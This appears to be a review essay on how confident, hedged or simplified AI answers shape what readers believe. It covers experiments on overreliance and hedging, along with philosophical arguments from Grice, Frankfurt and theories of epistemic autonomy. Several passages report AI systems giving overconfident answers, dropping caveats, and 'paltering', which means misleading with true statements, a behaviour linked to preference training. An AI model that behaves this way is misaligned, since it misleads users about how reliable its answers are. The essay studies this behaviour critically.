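Studies in which people make choices with money at stake come closer to real behaviour, and they also find the most support for uncertain advice. The subject and wording may explain much of this support. Gaertig and Simmons offered people probabilities and ranges about sports, whereas people who compare pairs of chatbot answers slightly disfavour hedging phrases.

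People who choose only once also have no time to learn who is reliable. Gaertig and Simmons note that earlier studies found people preferred overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones, at least when it was hard to find out who had been right. Better feedback might weaken that preference, although Sabouri's participants received feedback on every claim and still liked a style that had helped them little. None of these experiments let people use a candid assistant and an overconfident one on their own questions for several months before choosing one.

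## What confident answers and hedges do to readers

User ratings show which answers people like, but people can like a confident answer that leaves them with a false belief, or dislike a hedge that would have prevented one. To find out how an answer affects readers, researchers have to measure what people believe afterwards, how sure they are, and how often they are right. They also look for *overreliance*, which means accepting a wrong AI answer. Almost all of these experiments use questions with a known right answer so that researchers can count errors.

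Most of them leave out *suspension of judgment*, the philosophical term for leaving a question open. This is a sensible response when someone doesn't know enough to settle the question. A recent set of experiments measured how often people suspend judgment when they can ask an AI.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people across five experiments six questions about visual details in films. One question was about Agatha's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. Participants typed their answers and could always write "I don't know" or leave the box empty. Some could also send each question to an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, and read its short reply before answering.

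In the first experiment, participants who could not consult the AI suspended judgment on 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the team repeated the experiment with stored replies, and the figures were 44% and 3%.

Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI would get wrong. When an adviser is reliable, people who can consult it should follow its advice and say "I don't know" less often, so a fall in suspended judgment would not be a sign of carelessness. The team therefore picked details so minor that little text about them exists online, because a model trained mostly on text is likely to invent them. For example, Agatha wears a braid around her head, but three stored replies gave her finger waves, braids looped above the ears, and loose waves, respectively.

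The three stored replies to each of the six questions contradicted one another, so a faithful model would have hedged. But none of the replies included a hedge, and each participant saw only one of the three.

The later experiments added money. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows how often people declined and how often they were right, as percentages of all six questions.

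| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| 2 | Yes | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| 3 (payment reminder at every question) | No | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| 3 | Yes | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | No | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| 4 | Yes | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

In Study 2, participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it, although participants with the AI were right only about a third as often. They answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers with errors. Their scores were about the same as if they had copied every stored reply, which would have scored roughly 6% to 11%, depending on whether one accepts a reply that described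 a football kit as white and blue instead of white and red.

Money made people more careful about the advice. In Study 2, they asked for it on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and they were right more often. They declined to answer only slightly more often, perhaps because they had read the payment rule only once, at the start. When Study 3 repeated the rule at every question, money raised the share of declined questions by 6 percentage points among people with the AI and by 9 among people without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken this effect, but they found no significant evidence of this in any of the three experiments.

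The payments were small and not enough to stop people from answering at a loss. When the penalty equals the reward, answering makes money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. By the averages in Study 2, a person would have lost about 38 cents over six questions with the AI and about 7 cents without it, so both groups would have done better by declining every question.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. The confidence ratings allow a simpler explanation, that the threshold stayed the same and people believed they had passed it. Someone who feels 76% sure has no reason to write "I don't know". If this is right, a reply that lowered people's confidence should also lead them to suspend judgment more often. None of the five experiments tested this, because none included hedged advice.

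### The net value of AI advice

These results don't show whether AI advice helps people on balance, because the advice was nearly always wrong and so was far more likely to harm than help. Better models would have been more useful even on these six questions. The team tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on them, and all three failed on Monica's car, a Toyota Aygo, but were often right about the rest.

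People can also be overconfident on tasks where AI improves their performance. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which users of tools like ChatGPT scored higher on logical reasoning tests than people working alone, but overestimated their scores by a wide margin.

Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. If they did, it would mostly be reasonable. Marcoccia and colleagues measured the damage in the cases where the AI is wrong. The total damage also depends on how common those cases are and on whether readers can recognise them from the AI's wording.

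### How sure the model is and how sure it sounds

Readers usually can't tell when a model's answer is likely to be wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and recorded the probability each model assigned to the option it chose. For trivia questions, they had a version of GPT-4o judge whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Participants saw the question, the answer and the model's explanation, but not the probability, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

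The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. The readers' estimates scored 0.59 to 0.60, slightly above chance. The models' wording evidently conveyed little of the information in their probabilities, as Sadi and colleagues' results on hedges also suggested.

Readers also tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were. The size of that error may differ in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and people used to easier questions would expect higher accuracy. The models are also old now. The low AUROC is harder to explain this way, because it depends on how people rank the answers, not on how highly they rate them overall.

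In a further experiment, the team had the models rewrite their explanations to sound "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", at three lengths. Each step up in expressed certainty made readers clearly more confident. Readers also trusted long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) more than short ones (24 to 34 words), and short ones more than a nine-word reply that gave only the answer and how sure the model was. The long explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 compared with 0.57 for the nine-word replies.

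Longer answers therefore have both benefits and risks. A long reply about magnesium has room to mention how old the trial participants were and how weak the trials were. If the model instead uses that space to explain how magnesium acts on nerve cells, readers will probably believe the "yes" more firmly without having any better reason to.

The rewritten explanations also show that a model told to sound unsure can add a false caveat. One physics question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly chose their velocity. When told to sound unsure, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together.

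Steyvers and colleagues showed participants the different wordings at random, so they could estimate the effect of honest wording by keeping only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's probability, such as "not sure" on a low-probability answer. In this simulation, readers' confidence was better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones than with the models' default explanations.

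Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, however. They knew too little about the subjects to do better than the model. They gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time, and when they overrode it they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Unlike Marcoccia's participants, they also could not decline to answer. An accurate warning is of practical use only to someone who can do something other than follow the answer, such as look it up, ask someone else or leave the question open.

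### Confidence that readers supply themselves

People may see confidence in an AI that its behaviour doesn't justify. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments in which a total of 506 participants watched human and AI agents make simple perceptual choices and reported how confident the agent seemed in each one.

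People judged the AI to be more confident than the human even when the two behaved identically. Colombatto and Fleming found the same illusion with general-knowledge questions, but it was weaker when the agents were identifying emotions, a more subjective task. A further manipulation traced the illusion to what people already believed about the agents' abilities, so when they expect a machine to be good at something, they assume it is confident.

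People normally signal how confident they are and adjust their trust in each other accordingly, as Colombatto explained in an interview covered by HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*, but AI lacks those cues. This may help explain why participants in Zhou's experiment relied on plain answers about as often as on answers marked as certain. Without a signal of confidence, readers seem to judge an answer by their opinion of the machine. The link is only plausible, because Colombatto and Fleming's participants watched choices rather than reading a chatbot's prose, and an AI can seem confident without being believed.

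### From "maybe" to "certain"

When an answer does express confidence, small changes in wording have large effects. Zhou and colleagues showed people the opening of an AI's answer to a trivia question and recorded how often they relied on it. People relied on the answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Every figure is a multiple of four, so each probably comes from about 25 judgements, and the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be noise. Participants took these phrases seriously, even though models often use them badly.

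The same phrase can affect readers differently in another language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports a study of bilingual people, 45 each for French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, along with the start of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". They then chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves.

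People relied on strongly worded replies 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They were also more willing to rely on hedged replies in Japanese than the same people were in English. Japanese speakers routinely use expressions like "I think" and "maybe", so a reader has less reason to take them as a warning. GPT-4o followed this usage when prompted to express its confidence, with weak expressions in most of its Japanese answers but very few of its English ones. Counting hedges would make it seem more cautious in Japanese, even though readers were discounting those hedges.

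Rathi and colleagues estimated the danger by multiplying two rates:

> overreliance risk = share of strongly worded answers that are wrong × rate at which people rely on strong wording

For GPT-4o, this is 11.3% × 66.3%, or about 7.5%, in English and 14.9% × 78.9%, or about 11.7%, in Japanese. The formula gives the risk for a strongly worded answer but leaves out how often the model words its answers strongly. GPT-4o did so less often in Japanese, so Japanese users may not accept more confident errors overall. The two rates also come from different questions, and participants decided whether to rely on a reply without seeing the answer. There is better evidence that developers can't translate hedges from English and assume they will work.

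Whether a hedge is in the first person may matter too. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half of the questions. For one group, half of the answers contained a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, the hedge was impersonal, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". Participants could also use any other source.

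People who saw the first-person hedges had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right than people who saw no hedges. The impersonal hedges seemed to have similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. Gaertig and Simmons had found that saying "I am not sure" made human advisers look worse, so the wording that best protects readers may also lower their opinion of the adviser.

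The gain in accuracy is surprising because Kim and colleagues had placed the hedges on right and wrong answers at random. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong answer leaves a person with the right one, so if an AI is right half the time, rejecting its answers blindly would help as often as it hurt. Participants must have rejected wrong answers more often than right ones, presumably because a hedge prompted some of them to check. If the AI had been right nine times out of ten, random hedges would mostly have cast doubt on right answers, and anyone who didn't check would have been worse off.

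### Aiming the hedge

In a more recent experiment, *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) compared hedges placed only on errors with hedges placed according to the model's own uncertainty. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person tells an AI which pieces to place. The person can see the target pattern but not the board, while the AI can see the 24 available pieces. If the person asks for "the pink piece" and there are several, the AI may place the wrong one, and the person has only the AI's message to judge by.

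The researchers showed 210 British adults these exchanges and asked what they would do after each placement. They could accept it, undo it, ask the AI to explain, or give a more specific instruction. Only about 36% of the placements were right. Each participant saw one of five versions:

| What participants saw | Accepted right placements (%) | Accepted wrong placements (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79 | 78 |
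| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79 | 57 |
| The same, with hedges on wrong placements only | 74 | 36 |
| The same, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60 | 50 |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65 | 30 |

With the original messages, participants could not tell right placements from wrong ones. The AI had often just repeated the person's own vague words. Adding a precise description of the piece cut acceptance of wrong placements by 21 percentage points without affecting acceptance of right ones. The description added only about five words to a message of about 31, contained no hedge and did not make the AI seem less confident. It worked because participants could compare it with what they had asked for. Caveats that state a checkable fact, such as the age of the people in the magnesium trials, might help readers in the same way, although the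 experiment didn't include any.

For the well-aimed hedges, Poelitz and colleagues used the answer key to add expressions of doubt to about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. People accepted the hedged placements 34% of the time, down from 59% with the description alone. Acceptance of right placements went from 79% to 74%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People who saw these hedges detected errors about as well as people who could see the board.

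Real assistants have no answer key, so the team also tested a way of placing hedges without one. They asked the model, GPT-4.1, to estimate how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge whenever its estimates were widely spread. These hedges made the AI seem just as unsure as the well-aimed ones did, but they did not significantly change what people accepted. Acceptance of the errors they marked fell from 57% to 41%, which could have been chance. The hedges also marked 13 correct placements, and acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%. The researchers did not test that second drop for significance, but it suggests that a misplaced hedge can make people much less likely to accept a correct answer.

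This is weaker evidence against hedges based on a model's uncertainty than it first appears. Of the 42 placements the method marked, 29 (69%) were wrong. About 64% of all placements in the study were wrong, so marking them at random would have done nearly as well. The model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.5 on these placements, so it was no better than chance at telling wrong placements from right ones. The experiment therefore shows that nearly random hedges don't help people who, unlike Kim's participants, can't look things up. A signal as good as those Yona and colleagues surveyed would presumably do better, but it would still put some hedges on right answers.

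Hedges based on a model's own uncertainty will miss some errors. When Poelitz and colleagues filled the board with pieces resembling the right one, the model made many more mistakes, but its stated uncertainty barely rose. It usually chose a single lookalike, about as confidently as it would have chosen the right piece. A model that confuses two drugs with similar names could fail in the same way, and a user who had learned to trust its unhedged answers would have no warning.

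When hedges in the experiment were based on the model's uncertainty, participants accepted wrong placements that had no hedge 62% of the time, compared with 56% when no message had any hedges. The difference is too small to rely on, but it is consistent with people taking the lack of a hedge as reassurance.

### Learning to correct an overconfident AI

Users might learn from experience to discount an assistant that always sounds too sure. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 people over 50 rounds. In each round, participants saw a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and its confidence as a percentage. They said whether they thought the AI was right and found out immediately. The colours were equally common, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue, and the AI was counted as right half the time.

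One group had an overconfident AI. These participants judged it correctly 55% of the time in the first ten rounds, little better than guessing, and 87% of the time in the last ten, about the same as the group whose AI was neither overconfident nor underconfident. People with an underconfident AI learned equally well.

Li and Steyvers described the learning with a formula that turns the AI's stated confidence, c, into the chance of being right that the participant gives it, v:

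> log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the participant's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to changes in its confidence. After each round, the participant compares v with what happened and adjusts b and w by a fraction of the error. At a stated confidence of 50%, the last term is zero, so v depends only on b. Participants began with b at about 0.6, so they treated "50%" as a 65% chance of being right. After 50 rounds with the overconfident AI, b had fallen to about −1.9, and they treated "50%" as a 13% chance. This was much more accurate, because this AI was almost always wrong when it gave 50%.

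Another group had an AI that was more often right when its confidence was low. The group's accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of its members never learned the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. People evidently start by assuming that more confidence means more accuracy, and many can't stop assuming it.

These results are encouraging about biased confidence, but not about uninformative confidence. The overconfident AI was still much more confident when right than when wrong. Given the distributions that Li and Steyvers used, its AUROC was above 0.99, far higher than researchers have measured for any language model answering factual questions. People only had to learn what level of confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. They could not have learned this with an assistant that words every answer as a plain statement, because its right and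 wrong answers would sound equally confident.

The participants also learned the truth within seconds, 50 times in a row, whereas people who ask about magnesium may never learn it. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing, but they did not test this.

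## Whether a simplified answer wrongs the user

To wrong people is to deny them something they have a claim to, whether or not they end up worse off. A pharmacist who tells a customer that a barely tested medicine is thoroughly tested wrongs the customer even if the medicine works. An honest adviser who gives a confident but mistaken answer can harm someone without wronging them. Experiments on accuracy and reliance can measure harm, but they can't settle whether a simplified answer wrongs the user. That depends on what an assistant, or the company behind it, owes its users. Most arguments on this question appeal either to honesty or to people's ability to make up their own minds.

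### What an unhedged answer implies

The argument from honesty starts with a theory of how people convey more than their words mean. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) argued that conversation is usually cooperative, so listeners assume that speakers are contributing what the exchange needs. He spelled out this assumption as maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires, say only what they have adequate evidence for, and be relevant, clear and brief. A driver who has run out of petrol and hears "There is a garage round the corner" will conclude that the garage is probably open, because the speaker would have had no reason to mention a garage they knew to be closed. Grice called this kind of unstated message an *implicature*.

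Applied to a clean takeaway, the argument runs as follows:

1. People assume that someone who answers their question with a flat statement has adequate evidence for it and has included whatever they need for their purpose.
2. "Yes, magnesium helps you fall asleep" is a flat statement, and the person who asked is probably deciding whether to take it.
3. The answer therefore implies that the evidence is adequate and that no important condition is missing.
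4. Both implications are false.
5. An adviser who could easily have prevented a false implication, and didn't, has misled the listener.

A simplified answer can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, as with the sentences about the magnesium trials. Grice pointed out that a speaker who quietly breaks a maxim of conversation is liable to mislead.

The effect of an omission depends on whether the reader can notice it. In one of Grice's examples, a teacher recommends a student for a philosophy job by writing only that the student's English is excellent and that he attends regularly. The teacher obviously knows more, so the reader infers that the student is no good at philosophy. The reader can infer this only because the omission is visible, and someone who has never heard of the magnesium trials can't tell that the answer "yes" leaves anything out.

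Brevity is also one of Grice's maxims, but he thought that some maxims matter more than others, and that people judge long-winded speakers more mildly than speakers who say things they themselves believe to be false. He also described what a speaker should do when the maxims conflict. In his example, someone planning a holiday asks where a friend lives, and the companion replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." The reply is less informative than the traveller needs, and the traveller infers that the companion doesn't know the town. "Probably a little, at most" works in the same way. It is short, and it is vague only because the evidence doesn't support anything more exact. The trials support a good deal more than the evasive reply about magnesium says, so its vagueness can't be justified in this way.

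The theory also counts against unnecessary caveats. If someone asks whether something is true, and the speaker adds that it is certain and lists the evidence, the listener may wonder whether it is controversial. An assistant that added evidence and qualifications to the answer "Canberra" could make the user doubt a fact that geographers don't dispute.

One objection is that an assistant can't imply anything. On Grice's definition, a speaker who implies something must think that the listener can work it out, and it is doubtful that an assistant thinks this. But readers still make the assumption in the first premise, and that assumption misleads them. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, therefore judges a model's outputs by how they function, as claims that readers take to be justified, without attributing beliefs to the model. If only an agent can do wrong, the company could still have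 wronged the user, since it trains the assistant, publishes principles for its behaviour and offers it to the public as a source of answers.

Many chatbots carry a permanent notice saying that they can make mistakes, but it doesn't help readers decide which answers to doubt because it applies equally to every answer. A label of "60% sure" on every answer would have the same problem. One could object that the notice still cancels the implicature, since Grice allowed that speakers can do this by making clear that they are not following the usual rules. But most people presumably still treat the assistant's replies as answers, since it keeps giving them.

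### Frankfurt's charge

Some critics make a harsher accusation, that assistants don't care whether what they say is true. The idea comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose *On Bullshit* (1988) compared bullshit with lying. Frankfurt argued that liars must believe they know the truth, because they are trying to lead people away from it, and to that extent they respect it. Bullshitters, in his account, don't care whether their statements are true and choose them to suit their purpose, though some may well be true.

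DeVilling argues that preference training results in "bullshit without bullshitter", a process that is indifferent to truth although nobody in it has set out to deceive. Human raters reward answers that are fluent, helpful and polite. None of these qualities depends on truth, so the training makes the model produce whatever seems reliable.

The concept of bullshit may not apply to AI systems. Frankfurt compared humbug, a close relative of bullshit, with lying, which requires a certain state of mind. He treated it as a further question whether either has essential features that don't depend on the speaker's intentions and beliefs. If bullshit requires a certain state of mind, a system without one can't bullshit, and critics must accuse the company instead or drop the accusation. DeVilling avoids the problem by locating the indifference to truth in the reward.

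So the argument depends on the premise that the reward ignores truth, which is wrong as a general claim. Raters mark answers down slightly for factual errors, and benchmarks and some of OpenAI's training signals reward correct answers. DeVilling's paper is conceptual and offers examples rather than data. In one example, a model stated the time in Tokyo without access to a clock.

The charge of indifference to truth is more convincing as an account of how assistants come to omit caveats than of how they come to state false facts, because raters can reward truth only where they can see it. They may notice a wrong capital city, so training has some tendency to correct that error. They will seldom notice that an answer about magnesium has left out the age of the trial participants, so in that case the reward doesn't depend on whether the reader comes away with a true belief.

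*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some evidence for this version. It introduces a "Bullshit Index" to measure a model's indifference to truth, and reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback was associated with greater indifference. This training also made *paltering*, the use of true statements to mislead, more frequent and more harmful. Asking models to reason step by step before answering also increased paltering.

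Paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, doesn't perfectly fit Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech indifferent to the truth. Like a liar, a palterer has to keep track of the facts. The palterer is indifferent to whether the listener ends up with a true belief, and checking that each sentence is true doesn't ensure that.

The case against overconfident answers doesn't depend on Frankfurt. DeVilling describes a doctor who is 60% confident in a diagnosis and tells the patient, "You definitely have X." Even if the doctor cares deeply about the truth and the 60% is well calibrated, the patient has received a false account of how sure the doctor is. Accuracy across many patients doesn't make up for that, because each patient hears only one diagnosis and makes decisions based on it.

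DeVilling suggests judging answers by a ratio:

> Φ = confidence expressed / support from the evidence

A value near 1 means that the wording is as strong as the evidence allows. The clean takeaway about magnesium would score well above 1, and the evasive reply would score below it. This is a useful reminder that an answer can claim too much or too little, but it isn't yet a measurement, because nobody has a common scale for the strength of a sentence and the strength of a body of evidence. DeVilling concedes that measuring the support is an unsolved problem.

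### When a simplification is true enough

Scientists often say things that are not strictly true. A physicist calculating the pressure of a gas may treat its molecules as if they took up no space and didn't attract one another. Nobody thinks physicists wrong their students by teaching this. The philosopher Catherine Elgin holds that such a falsehood can be "true enough" when the inaccuracy makes no difference to the purpose at hand. Including every correction might even leave the student understanding less.

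If that is right for gases, it could be right for advice about sleep. "Magnesium might help a little" leaves out the confidence interval, the trial in Iran and the 28-point scale, but a healthy person considering a cheap bottle of pills loses nothing by not hearing about them. The argument from honesty therefore can't show that simplification is wrong in itself. Its first premise is only that an answer should include what readers need for their purpose, and for most purposes they don't need most caveats.

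The defence has limits, however. Students eventually learn that the ideal gas law is an approximation, and they learn when it fails. A reader of "Magnesium helps you fall asleep about 17 minutes faster" gets no hint that the claim is an approximation, and so can't tell when it is too rough to rely on, as it would be for deciding to stop a prescribed treatment.

The reason for the simplification also matters. Nguyen writes in *The seductions of clarity* that Elgin allows untruths in a model, but the choice of model must still aim at getting the world right overall. A teacher who leaves out molecular attraction because it hardly affects the result meets that condition. An assistant that leaves out the quality of the trials because raters preferred shorter openings meets it only by luck, even if the two simplifications look alike.

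Sometimes the reader needs to know about the complication. *In defence of obfuscation* (Hoeg, 2023) argues that precision sometimes requires language to reproduce the incoherence and uncertainty of reality. "Experts disagree about whether to recommend magnesium" is less tidy than a verdict, but it describes the state of the question more exactly. The same argument could excuse a lot of bad writing, so it needs a test. Vagueness is justified if it matches something unsettled in the evidence, but not if it only spares the assistant from committing itself.

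### Thinking for oneself and depending on others

The other group of arguments is about *epistemic autonomy*, a person's capacity to form and revise beliefs by their own assessment of reasons, including reasons for trusting someone. Under this definition, a person can rely on others and still be autonomous. But Kant urged people to use their own reason, and a strict reader of Kant might conclude that anyone who asks an assistant about magnesium instead of reading the trials has already given up some autonomy.

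The ideal is impossible to meet if taken that strictly. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that people can't avoid depending on what others know and that such dependence can be rational. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) takes up the point, noting that no individual has the time, ability or resources to master every subject. Someone who insisted on assessing the sleep research alone would probably do it badly, and would use their reason better by deferring to a good reviewer.

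A more plausible ideal is competent dependence, which means relying on others while being able to judge whom to rely on, for what and how far. Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026) defend a view of this sort in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*. They treat autonomy as a matter of degree and list several features that contribute to it: working things out oneself, trusting others for good reasons, forming beliefs in ways that don't bypass one's own abilities, and believing conscientiously. In their example, a nine-year-old and a professional editor both use the writing tool Grammarly. Because only the editor can see when a correction is wrong, her autonomy stays high while the child's is minimal.

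By the same reasoning, a clean takeaway could respect one reader's autonomy and not another's. A pharmacist who reads "Take magnesium before bed" can supply the missing warning about kidney disease, but a patient with kidney disease may not be able to. An assistant usually doesn't know which of them is asking. Bracker and van Woudenberg also warn of "autonomy self-deception", in which people become dependent on the tool while believing they are still competent. A reader who can repeat the 17-minute figure may feel well informed about magnesium without knowing anything that would help them judge the figure.

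The argument from competent dependence can be put like this:

1. People who rely on an adviser keep their epistemic autonomy only if they can judge when to trust the adviser.
2. To judge this, they need signs that distinguish the adviser's well-supported answers from the doubtful ones.
3. An assistant that gives every answer as a clean takeaway removes those signs.
4. So it reduces its users' autonomy, even on occasions when its answer is right.

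In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues support the second premise. They argue that users should match their trust to how trustworthy the system is, but that chatbots make this difficult because their workings are hidden and their language is so easy to read that people stop noticing the tool. Heersmink and colleagues wrote about early chatbots, and today's make fewer mistakes, but greater accuracy doesn't make the workings of a chatbot any less hidden.

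*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) compares AI systems with tools whose failures a skilled user can notice. A broken shovel looks and feels broken, and radiologists learn to recognise when a patient has breathed during an MRI scan and spoiled the image. Skilled users can then stop relying on the tool and start examining it. AI systems mostly lack such signals, so people carry on with a mistaken sense of certainty and can't tell whether their decisions are serving their own goals. A well-placed caveat is a failure signal of this kind, though the paper is about decision support in general, not caveats.

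It is fair to object that, where errors are rare and do little harm, users who know how reliable an assistant is overall don't need a separate signal for every answer. People trust a good encyclopedia without grading its sentences. The objection is weaker for health questions, because an assistant may be excellent on capital cities and mediocre on supplements, and users can't tell from its general reputation which kind of question they have just asked.

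Buijsman and colleagues don't think every loss of autonomy is bad. They think of autonomy as specific to a domain, such as diagnosing patients or writing code. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided, but writes better programs with an AI's help, may have lost autonomy in one task and gained it in pursuing larger goals. Someone who lets an assistant settle the magnesium question might likewise have more attention left for their work or children. Buijsman and colleagues worry more about people losing control over their decisions and values, and whether to take a supplement is a decision, though a small one.

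Help can also make a person more autonomous. In *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025) argue that when patients must decide whether to consent to a treatment, a well-designed language model could help them understand the information and work out what they value. On their "scaffolded" view of autonomy, people are no less autonomous for making everyday decisions with the support of maps, calculators and other people's advice. This view implies that some cautious answers may make a patient less autonomous, since a patient who receives many caveats and can't tell which ones matter may be less able to decide, despite having more information.

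### Clarity as a reason to stop asking

Nguyen's argument explains how an answer could interfere with a person's thinking while seeming to help it. It can be set out in four steps:

1. People can't investigate everything fully, so they need a quick way to tell when they have thought enough about a question.
2. One of the signals they use is the feeling of clarity. Confusion prompts them to go on, and clarity tells them that they can stop.
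3. The feeling can occur without any real understanding.
4. So whatever produces the feeling without the understanding will lead people to stop too early, before they find the flaws.

Nguyen argues that creatures with limited attention have to use shortcuts of this kind, whereas many critics blame oversimplification on laziness or gullibility. People can also exploit these shortcuts without meaning to. Nguyen compares this to an excellent pastry shop, which can threaten a customer's diet without its owner meaning any harm. Bureaucratic scores are a more serious example. Institutions reduce complicated matters, such as the quality of an education, to numbers because numbers are easy to combine and pass on. A number leaves out most of the context, but it is so convenient that people stop asking whether it measures the right thing.

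The "17 minutes" in the clean takeaway is such a number. It is easy to remember and compare, and it sounds like the result of a thorough investigation. A reader who sees it is unlikely to wonder about the ages or diets of the people it came from. Nguyen would also expect false clarity to last in a subject like sleep, because people who take magnesium seldom get a clear sign that their theory is wrong, as engineers do when a bridge falls down.

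The argument depends mostly on its second step, which Nguyen calls a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. The supporting evidence is about *fluency*, the ease with which people take in information. In experiments, people were more inclined to believe a statement if it was familiar or in a more legible typeface. But believing a statement is not quite the same as no longer looking into the question. The finding that people who can consult an AI rarely say "I don't know" fits Nguyen's account, but it also fits other explanations.

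It is also uncertain how well the argument applies to a one-line answer. Nguyen concedes that ease alone might not stop someone from pursuing an important question. He suggests that systems of thought have a more powerful effect when they give people a feeling of full understanding, in which facts seem to fit together and new explanations come easily. If he is right, the shortest answers may not be the most seductive. Unlike a conspiracy theory, "Yes, take magnesium" doesn't give people that feeling. "Magnesium calms the nervous system, so your body can settle into its natural sleep rhythm" comes closer, because it seems to explain why some people sleep badly and what to do about it.

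Nguyen also reports a good argument on the other side. The psychologists Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach calculated that believing what is easy to process is a sound policy as long as people meet more true statements than false ones, and that it gets better as the proportion of true statements rises. If an assistant's clear answers were right nineteen times out of twenty, its users would generally do well to accept them. They would waste attention by following Nguyen's advice to grow suspicious of ideas that are too easy to accept. The policy fails on questions where the assistant sounds just as clear but is much less reliable. A caveat on those questions would let users keep accepting clear answers to the rest.

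### Keeping a belief open to revision

Stopping early matters less if people can easily start again. *AI and Epistemic Agency* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) argues that AI can make it harder for people to exercise "epistemic agency", their control over forming and revising their beliefs. Its main example is Claire, who grew up in a racist environment and later has the chance to learn that science doesn't support what she was taught. But manipulators may use AI to target her with propaganda. She may be in an epistemic bubble, where relevant voices are missing, perhaps by accident. Or AI may keep presenting her with statistical correlations, which she takes as support for her old belief even though they don't show causes.

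Claire remains free to change her mind throughout, but Coeckelbergh argues that her surroundings make it harder for her to use that freedom. He compares the effect to *nudging*, which means steering people's choices by how one presents the options, without removing any of them.

His examples mostly concern social media, and an answer about magnesium is very different from white supremacist propaganda. But an answer that leaves out the disagreement among specialists resembles a very small epistemic bubble, in which the reader sees one view and doesn't know there are others. Caveats also help readers revise their beliefs. Someone who has read "most of the trials were small" knows that a large trial should change their mind, while someone who has read only "yes" may see the same news as one more contradictory headline.

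An assistant has an advantage over a bubble, because a user can always ask how good the evidence is and will often get a decent answer. This makes it easy for users to revise their views, but only if they think to ask, and a simplified answer gives them no particular reason to.

### Paternalism in both directions

People have a claim to decide how to use their own attention, so even if caveats protect their autonomy, an assistant need not always include them. A user who writes "yes or no, please" has made such a decision, and an assistant that replies with three paragraphs overrules it.

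*Epistemic paternalism* means interfering with what people learn, or how they inquire, for their own good and without their consent. The charge usually falls on those who withhold information. A company would be acting paternalistically if it removed the caveats about magnesium because it thought that ordinary readers would be confused by them, or would take "weak evidence" to mean "doesn't work". Such a fear isn't groundless, since some readers do make that mistake, but it treats them as people to manage rather than inform. (Caveats that have vanished through preference training are a different matter. Nobody withheld them for the reader's good.)

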